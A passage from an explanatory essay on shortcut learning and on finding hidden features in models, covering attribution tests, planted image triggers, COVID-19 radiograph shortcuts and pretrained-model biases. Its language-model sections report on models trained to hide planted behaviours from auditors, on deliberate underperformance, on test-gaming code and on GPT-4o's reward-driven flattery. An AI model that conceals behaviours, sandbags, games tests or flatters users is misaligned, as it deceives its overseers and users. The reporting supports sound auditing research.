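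They also used this effect to search for rules without a person marking pixels. A computer trains a model, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, trains another model that must avoid them, and repeats. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained without the squares. But some later models began to use the squares again, so an expert still has to compare the models and choose one.

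Some newer methods penalise learned features instead of regions. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses pairs of inputs that differ only in a known shortcut. For each input, it multiplies the value of each learned feature by that feature's weight in the last layer. If a feature has a weight of 1.5 and a value of 2 with the shortcut and 0 without it, its contribution changes from 3 to 0. Training then penalises such differences. The developer doesn't have to draw a mask, so in principle the method could also handle a tint or another shortcut that shares pixels with the core feature. The developer still has to name the shortcut and produce a pair in which nothing else changes.

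## Blind tests: can developers find a feature nobody told them about

The physicians in the COVID-19 project noticed that their network responded to children's shoulder bones, but nobody knows how many other shortcuts they missed. To measure how often people find an unsuspected feature, experimenters plant one, usually in four steps:

1. Train a model on altered data so that it learns to rely on a chosen feature, such as a tag.
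2. Add the feature to new inputs and check that the outputs change.
3. Give the model to people, or to a program, without naming the feature.
4. Count how often they find it.

Blind tests also need a normal model for comparison, because someone who suspects every model would catch every faulty one. Some searchers start without knowing that the model has a fault, while others know which output is wrong and only have to find the cause.

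### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs on pictures where they had placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown only sky or bamboo, with no animal, the network gave the matching animal label 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

The researchers compared the heatmaps of 15 attribution methods with an ideal heatmap that gave all the weight to the background. Their similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. A second comparison gave scores of 0.78 to 0.98, but high scores were easier to get because the researchers built its ideal heatmap partly from each method's own output. Most of the methods therefore highlighted the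 background, at least in pictures chosen because they contained it.

To see whether this helps people, they asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for three attribution methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, and integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one.

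| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the background model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. While a shortcut still works, wrong predictions won't reveal that a model relies on it.

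### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations also help someone who does not suspect a particular shortcut. They used models that estimated bone age from hand radiographs, graded arthritis in knees or recognised dog breeds. To create a shortcut, they planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background and tied it to one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands. The spurious score measures how often adding this signal moves an image into that class. It was above 0.85 for the shortcut models and below 0.1 for the normal models.

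The study tested four attribution methods by comparing pairs of heatmaps. The table gives the range of similarity scores for bone age. The study treats scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Question | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the method reveal a known signal? | Shortcut model on images with the signal, and the ideal heatmap | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
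| Would a developer miss an unknown signal? | Shortcut model and normal model, on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Would a normal model cause a false alarm? | Normal model and shortcut model, on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A high score is good in the first row and bad in the other two. The methods were fairly good at highlighting a known tag and poor at revealing the blur. The blur result is less certain than it looks, because an appendix table lists much higher agreement for the blur model, between 0.49 and 0.92.

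False alarms are a serious problem because the heatmaps of normal models also highlighted the tag, although adding the tag hardly ever changed those models' answers. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore still has to remove it and check whether the output changes. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, was the best of the four methods at highlighting the known tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm score. This may be because heatmaps from methods of this kind barely depend on the weights in a network's later layers, as Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2020. Such a heatmap may partly show what stands out in the picture rather than what the model uses.

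The middle row is harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, so the shortcut model's heatmaps looked different from the normal model's. But a developer normally has only one model and can't make this comparison. Two normal models might also differ by about as much.

The researchers also tested concept activation, in which a developer trains a probe on example images to recognise a concept, such as the tag, and then measures how strongly a class's score rises along the direction the probe found. This revealed reliance on the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but not on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the shortcut models and the normal ones, so a developer who didn't think to test for the tag would have had no warning.

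An automatic version of the method cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, so nobody has to name them in advance. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

A third approach ranks the training images by how much each one affects the loss on a test image. If the test image and the highest-ranked training images all have tags, the developer has a clue that the model relies on them. But the developer has to choose a test image with a tag and notice what the images share. The highest-ranked images also belonged to the correct class more often for shortcut models than for normal ones, which could make the shortcut models look more trustworthy.

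### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then gave explanations of a dog-breed classifier to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. Participants used the same kind of five-point scale as in the earlier study. The control group saw only the predictions.

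| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants clearly rejected the shortcut model only when they had both a warning and concept activation. The researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective for people without a warning.

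The medians support a slightly milder conclusion. When people had no warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the shortcut model's rating from 4 to 3, and these differences were statistically significant. SmoothGrad and concept activation therefore made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model than about the normal one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a developer who gave that rating might still deploy the model. The ranking of training images did not help people tell the two models apart at all.

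### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a shortcut

A developer who suspects the model relies on the tag can examine films that have it, look at the attribution for the class they think it favours, or collect tagged films and test the tag as a concept. They can also paste the tag onto other films and count how many answers change. A developer without that suspicion doesn't know which films, class or concept to examine.

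Attribution did help people discover tags, padding and a letter R that they had not suspected during correction cycles, but those shortcuts were visible and common in the images they inspected. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the source tag, so ten random ones have an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. If only 1% had it, the chance would be about 10%. Adebayo and colleagues tested for unknown signals using only images without the signal, which is a less favourable case than many developers face.

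Even with the right images, a person has to recognise what a heatmap shows. A bright spot on a tag is easy to interpret, but a blurred background covers much of the image and has no outline, so the heatmap may show nothing that a person would call a feature.

### Planted triggers in an image classifier

If the available images don't contain the feature, developers can use a computer to try to construct it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with attribution. The researchers planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, four of each kind below. Each trigger was meant to cause one particular wrong answer.

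| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto the image | A smiley face leads to the answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin leads to "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object in the scene | A fork leads to "cicada" | 31–43% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 points, so a normal test would not have revealed what was wrong. The object triggers were much weaker than the others, and none would have met the 0.85 standard that Adebayo and colleagues used.

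The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods images that contained the patches. They measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location and compared the methods with a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The test is strict, because a heatmap that highlighted only the smile on the smiley face would score low even though a person might find it useful. But the test used images that contained the trigger, and a developer looking for an unknown fault may not have any.

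Feature synthesis doesn't need such images. It starts with an answer, such as "cicada", and repeatedly adjusts a patch or a whole image until the network gives that answer with high confidence. If the network associates forks with cicadas, the result may look like a fork. One of the researchers' new methods instead searches a large collection of natural images for those that affect the network in the same way as the synthetic patches.

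They tested nine synthesis methods with 1,000 people. Each person saw ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best single method led people to the right answer 49% of the time, averaged over the triggers. If we assume that people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, they recognised about 42% of them:

(0.49 − 0.125) ÷ (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.42

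No method worked for the style triggers. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

The survey was easier than real debugging in two ways. The researchers had already chosen which of the network's 1,000 possible answers the synthesis methods would investigate, and participants picked the trigger from eight options that included the right one. A developer who first had to notice the problem with cicadas, and then describe the cause without a list, would probably succeed less often.

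### A competition with secret triggers

The same network contained four secret object triggers, which were used in a public competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports guesses from five entries. Two entries found all four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two found three, and one found only the spoon. These results are better evidence of discovery than the survey, because the entrants had no list of options. Some of these triggers were also weak, working between 18% and 40% of the time.

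One of the two fully successful entries, TextCAVs, converts words into directions in the network's internal activity and measures how strongly each word affects a given answer. To find the triggers automatically, it looks for words that affect the altered network more than they affect an ordinary ImageNet network. The other successful entry generates patches and compares the altered network with an unaltered one. This comparison helps a great deal because it filters out everything that ordinary networks associate with drums or lawn mowers. A developer whose network learned a shortcut during its original training has no clean copy to compare it with. They could train another network, but one trained on the same data may learn the same shortcut.

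The second entry also set a new record on the original 12 triggers. Several methods from the two projects helped people find the patches and objects, but people still could not find the style triggers. This fits the results for the blurred background, which also changes how a picture looks rather than adding something to it.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

In language models, experimenters usually plant a behaviour, which may depend on a feature of the conversation. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward signal, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that skilled people can succeed without being told what to look for. But four teams examining one model can't establish a success rate, since three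 successes in four would be unsurprising at any true rate from about 20% to 99%. In a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. They gave it 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours and seldom disclosed it when asked. One behaviour was to always flatter the user. Another was to give only positive feedback to users who worked at the AI company Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else, so versions with this behaviour relied on the user's employer as a feature.

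The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it could always chat with the model. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The table shows how the agent's success rate changed with some of the additional tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| One of three prompting tools, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
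| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. Their advantage came from the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. White-box tools, which read or change the model's internal activity, did less well, although some helped with certain behaviours. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, split a model's activity into components that people can often label. With them, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them.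 But two of the black-box tools with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. They trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model, in one of two ways, not to disclose it. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations. Plain-text continuation found over 80% of the behaviours in the models trained on documents, probably in part because it led them to write similar documents. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the agent less successful. Results from one kind of planted behaviour may therefore be a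 poor guide to results from another.

### Why useful evidence did not always help the agent

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent identify the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two thirds of the runs in which the agent could ask for plain-text continuations without a helper, it never did so. With summaries from Petri, it found a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, because the summaries distracted it and it spent less time on its own questions. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

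The agent also failed to understand some of the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by pointing to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. So even if a tool scores well when tested alone, an investigator using it may not find the feature. The researchers acknowledge that more capable agents may use the same tools better.

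### How practitioners look for faults

The participants in blind tests knew that their task was to judge or investigate a model. In everyday work, developers must first decide to look for a shortcut. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024), in *iNNspector*, interviewed three developers about how they debug neural networks. The developers wanted to compare versions of a model and see summary figures such as loss and accuracy. They kept track of their models partly with file names, folders and their own scripts. Their interest in a network's internal activity varied, and they often wished for automatic detection of careless mistakes.

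Three developers are too few to represent the profession, and the interviews were meant to help design a debugging program, not to study shortcuts. Still, developers who rely mainly on loss and accuracy could easily miss a shortcut. Spinner and colleagues also point out that attribution can explain only inputs that a developer thinks to examine. Their example is a car whose driver-assistance system mistook the moon for a traffic light. Attribution could have revealed this error in advance only if the test images had included the moon.

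Practitioners who use explanation tools may trust them too much. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) examines how data scientists use two such tools. One builds models that add up a separate curve for each feature, and the other, SHAP, divides a prediction among the features. The researchers interviewed six people about common problems in their work, observed 11 data scientists using the tools and surveyed 197 more. Jude (2020), a student who summarized the study, reports that the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools.

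Faults can be hard to find even in a simple model. Adebayo and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people had to spot the mistakes of a linear model that predicted house prices. Participants found this difficult even though they could see the weight of every feature. The difficulty of finding faults therefore comes partly from the people looking for them, not only from the opacity of neural networks.

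### Whether planted features are easier to find than natural ones

Results from blind tests apply to real shortcuts only if planted features are about as hard to find, and there are several reasons to think they are easier. Casper and colleagues note that planting a feature usually creates an abnormally strong link between the trigger and the answer. For language models, Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of the model's internal activity, whereas a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Searchers in many of these tests also know there is something to find, so they keep looking.

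Planted features are also conspicuous once someone sees them, because nobody expects a fork to make a network answer "cicada". But a network trained on ordinary photographs also learns to associate forks with food, and a developer who saw a fork in a synthetic image for a dish might think nothing of it. Natural shortcuts often reflect plausible associations like this one, which is why models can learn them from real data.

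In other respects, natural shortcuts may be easier to find than planted ones. Developers can guess many of them from experience, such as backgrounds, hospital tags and scanner types, but they would have no such reason to guess cicadas or forks. Natural shortcuts also appear in the training data, where a developer can look for them. And an ordinary image classifier has not been trained to hide what it relies on, unlike the models in *AuditBench*.

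Searchers can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues applied their search through natural images to an ordinary ResNet-18 and found that adding a picture of a young child made the network misclassify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle, probably because children often appear with tricycles in the training photographs. The same method found only one of the four secret triggers in the competition, so planted features aren't always easier to find, although the two tasks were too different to compare directly. Nobody can calculate a success rate for the unplanted weaknesses, because nobody knows how many the search missed.

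A tool that can't find strong planted features probably won't find subtle natural ones of the same kind. Success with planted features is much weaker evidence that it will find natural ones, so Casper and colleagues describe planted triggers as a basic sanity check.

This also limits what a developer can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a language model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the behaviour exists falls to 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 1), or about 30%. At the 22% success rate for the hardest models, it falls only to 44%. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume no false alarms. Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses, so its success rates do not show how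 often it would report a hidden behaviour in a normal model.

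## Observation of models built for real use

In the blind tests, experimenters could check every guess because they had planted the feature themselves. With a model built for real use, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so investigators have to infer the model's basis from its errors, its heatmaps and its responses to edited inputs. If they developed the model, they can also examine its training records.

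### COVID-19 models trained on separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease very accurately in chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that the groups had taken images of patients with COVID-19 from one source and images of patients without it from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would also predict the diagnosis.

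The researchers trained their own networks instead of testing the published ones. They used the same kind of data and a design that some of the groups behind the published networks had used. Because random choices in training can produce different models, they eventually audited hundreds, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

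The study assembled two datasets. Dataset I followed the usual approach, and Dataset II was meant to be fairer because all its images came from one region of Spain.

| | Source of COVID-19 images | Source of other images |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 radiographs from scientific papers and websites, shared on GitHub | 112,120 radiographs from one American hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596 radiographs from several hospitals around Valencia | 96,270 radiographs from one hospital in the same region |

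DeGrave and colleagues tested each model on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other dataset. The table gives the AUC, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Trained on | Same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The model trained on Dataset I lost about half of its advantage over guessing:

(0.992 − 0.76) ÷ (0.992 − 0.5) ≈ 0.47

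For Dataset II the loss was about 60%, so choosing hospitals from one region had not solved the problem.

Such a fall could also occur because the two datasets pose different tasks, since radiographs in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of COVID-19 than radiographs of everyone who tested positive. To check this, the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained. It also remained when they used simpler models. Shortcuts are therefore the most likely explanation, but the accuracy figures do not show which shortcuts the models used.

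### Markers, shoulders and image borders

DeGrave and colleagues first used an attribution method to find the shortcuts. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, like the letter R that the correction project tried to remove. Other highlighted areas included arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely look at any of these for signs of COVID-19.

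They then trained image generators to turn negative radiographs into convincing positive ones and the reverse. One generator alters an image until another network can't distinguish it from a real image of the opposite class. A second generator must turn the result back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

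The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes together were enough to reverse the classifiers' answers. This result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The generators pick up any difference between the two collections, whether or not a classifier uses it.

The best evidence comes from editing one feature at a time. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images. They give the models' outputs as log-odds, and the last two columns show these as probabilities of COVID-19.

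| Edit | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative image | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported p-values, no random patch lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker edit did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. The networks therefore responded to the markers themselves, not just to having something pasted in.

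However, none of these three edits would have changed the diagnosis at a cut-off of 50%, so the networks must have relied on other features as well.

### Why a good external score was not enough

The images in Dataset II came from the same region, but the positive and negative ones still came from different hospitals and different years. Some of the differences were large. In 58% of the positive images, but only about 5% of the negative ones, the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back. A model that looked only at the direction of the X-rays would have reached an AUC of about 0.77 on this dataset:

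(1 + 0.581 − 0.047) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.77

In Dataset I, such views made up 26% of the GitHub images and 40% of the American hospital's images, so the same rule would probably have done worse than guessing. An external test can expose a shortcut like this one because the shortcut's relation to the diagnosis changes between datasets.

Other shortcuts may work equally well in both datasets. Networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-rays reached an AUC of at least 0.949 on the other dataset. If 60% of positive patients and 40% of negative patients were men at every hospital, a COVID-19 model could reach an AUC of 0.6 at each one from sex alone. Shoulder position did differ between positive and negative patients in the same way in both datasets, and may account for part of the external score of 0.76.

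They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, because half of the advantage disappeared in the external test and shortcuts that work in both datasets could explain some of the rest. Their conclusion is plausible, but nobody measured how much the shoulders contributed to the external score. Some of the lost accuracy could also have come from genuine signs that look different on another hospital's equipment.

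### Contrast and sharpness

Developers can hide the side markers and shoulders in a chest X-ray by masking everything outside the lungs. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, note that shortcuts remained in data masked this way. They suspected image contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the image-processing software. These properties affect the same pixels that show the disease, so masking can't remove them.

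They built detectors for the two shortcuts as follows:

1. Take 46,894 normal chest radiographs and divide them into two random halves.
2. Change the contrast of one half, or its sharpness for the other detector.
3. Train a network to tell the halves apart. As no image shows disease, it can learn only the change in contrast or sharpness.
4. Check that the detector can't separate positive from negative patients in a COVID-19 dataset that should be free of the shortcut.
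5. Add the shortcut to one class in that dataset and check that the detector now separates the classes perfectly.

For the fourth step, they used radiographs from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. Its positive and negative images came from the same hospitals during the same months, so they were much better matched than those in Dataset II. The detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.56 on the original images, close to guessing, and separated the classes perfectly after the researchers added the shortcut.

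The table shows how well the detectors then separated positive from negative patients in other COVID-19 datasets.

| Dataset | AUC from sharpness | AUC from contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx, a popular public collection | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV, hospitals around Valencia | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, several institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |

So a network that had never seen a COVID-19 case could identify many of the positive images in COVIDx from their sharpness alone. Zhang and colleagues also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images.

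| Classifier trained on | AUC, same source | AUC, three outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

A developer who compared only the first column would choose the classifier that barely works elsewhere. The Henry Ford result is encouraging because careful data collection seems to have prevented most of the loss in performance. But DeGrave and colleagues showed that a stable score does not prove that the classifier relies on signs of disease.

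The detectors show that COVIDx contains the shortcuts, but not that the classifier trained on it used them. Zhang and colleagues do not report changing the contrast of test images and measuring the classifier's response, which would test this directly. COVIDx may also have other shortcuts that explain part of the fall. Since one sharpness detector scored 0.56 on data that should have been clean, small differences from 0.5 mean little. The method is still useful because a developer can check a dataset before training a model on it, although only for shortcuts the developer already suspects.

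### Shortcuts inherited from pretrained models

Developers often start from a model that someone else has pretrained on a large collection of images without labels for the task. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the developer trains a small classifier on those numbers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) asked whether such models already contain shortcuts that the classifiers inherit.

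Pretrained models of this kind don't output a diagnosis, so the researchers explained the similarity between images instead. A common measure of similarity multiplies the corresponding numbers that the model produces for two images and adds up the results. Suppose a model describes a radiograph with two numbers, one for printed text and one for cloudy lungs, and two COVID-19 images both have the values 3 and 1. Their similarity is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, and text accounts for 9 of that. The researchers' method, BiLRP, traces each product back to a pair of regions in the two images.

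The researchers applied it to PubMedCLIP, which had learned to match radiology images with their captions. In the examples they show, the model represented two COVID-19 radiographs as similar because both had text printed on them.

They then trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's numbers, again using images from GitHub and from an American institution. Its balanced accuracy was 88.6%. It classified all the American images correctly, but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images (40%). With so few images, the true rate could be from about 20% to 60%. The inherited reliance on text is a likely cause, but all the positive training images came from GitHub, so the classifier could also have learned other differences between the sources.

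Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers on top of three general image models to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. Their BiLRP analysis indicated that CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures from the internet, relied on a logo in the corner of some garbage truck pictures. All three models responded to people in the fish pictures and largely ignored the fish. The researchers then tested the classifiers on truck pictures with a logo added to each, and on fish pictures that all included people.

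| Pretrained model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Comparison model, trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the training methods. Text in a picture helps CLIP match the picture to its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough for that. This explanation fits the results, but CLIP was also trained on different pictures, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

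### Repairing the pretrained model

A developer can correct each classifier separately or repair the pretrained model they share. Kauffmann and colleagues tried the second approach by removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on ordinary truck pictures stayed the same.

They also repaired a program that inspects factory products for defects. It compares each new picture with pictures of flawless products and flags the product if the difference is large. Attribution showed that the program responded partly to fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths such detail, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all the pictures slightly before inspection solved most of the problem. The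 F1 score had fallen from 0.92 to 0.80 with the new shrinking method, and was 0.93 with the blur.

These repairs worked on the shortcuts the researchers designed them for. The researchers do not report repairing the COVID-19 classifier, where the stakes are highest. Repairing a shared model can also harm some users, because a program that reads road signs needs the same text that misleads a truck classifier.

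### Chest drains and scanners in MedCLIP

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, looked for shortcuts in MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and reports. They kept its image network fixed, attached 17 probes at successive depths, and trained the probes to detect a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart in X-rays from two large public collections.

The last probe detected collapsed lungs in the American collection with an AUC of 0.840 for patients with a chest drain and 0.812 for those without. This gap is much smaller than that of an earlier network cited in the paper, which scored 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. According to the labels used, 63% of the test patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 46% of the others. Detecting the drain alone would therefore give an AUC of about 0.59, so it cannot account for most of the probe's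 performance.

The researchers also measured confidence, the distance between a predicted probability and 0.5, at every depth. In earlier experiments with planted features, shortcuts confined to one place, such as a coloured square, had raised confidence in later layers, while noise spread over the whole image had raised it in earlier ones. In MedCLIP, confidence about collapsed lungs rose from the 13th of 16 blocks onwards for patients who had the disease, whether or not they had a drain. In the Spanish collection, where the researchers compared two makes of scanner, it rose at the third block.

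Pedersen and colleagues interpret the late rise as a sign of the drain and the early one as a possible sign of the scanner. The evidence is weak. Confidence about enlarged hearts also rose at block 13, in a comparison that did not involve drains, so block 13 may simply be where the network recognises disease. For one make of scanner, the test set had only four patients with a collapsed lung, and that scanner's images also had a letter R in the corner. The researchers say that these curves cannot show which kind of shortcut is present.

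Some drain labels were also wrong. A program had labelled the images of patients without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers looked at five of these images, they found visible drains in three labelled as having none. They did not add drains to any images or remove them, so the study does not directly measure reliance on drains.

### Flattery that passed the tests

A language model may favor the wrong feature because of how its replies were scored in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If a signal gives higher scores to replies with some irrelevant property, the model learns to write replies with that property.

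OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

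The update combined several changes, including better use of the model's memory of past conversations, newer data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two replies get scores from the main signal and from user feedback. The last two columns combine these scores with different weights.

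| Reply | Main signal | User feedback | 90% main, 10% feedback | 60% main, 40% feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Neither signal has changed, but the flattering reply wins once feedback counts for more.

Before the release, OpenAI checked the new version in several ways.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
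| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for flattery | None existed in the release process |

OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to users' response in the trial than to testers' unease. The trial was a poor check for flattery because, like the training, it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering and also improves its results in the trial.

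OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the feedback signal, so we don't know how much each change contributed to the flattery.

### Goblins and a reward for playfulness

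OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complain that the model is overfamiliar. OpenAI finds that "goblin" has become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. |
| March 2026 | Mentions increase further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI links them to a personality setting called "Nerdy" and withdraws it. |
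| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentions the creatures even more often. OpenAI publishes its explanation on 29 April. |

The Nerdy setting told the model to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, mentions were therefore about 78 times as common with the setting as without it:

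(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

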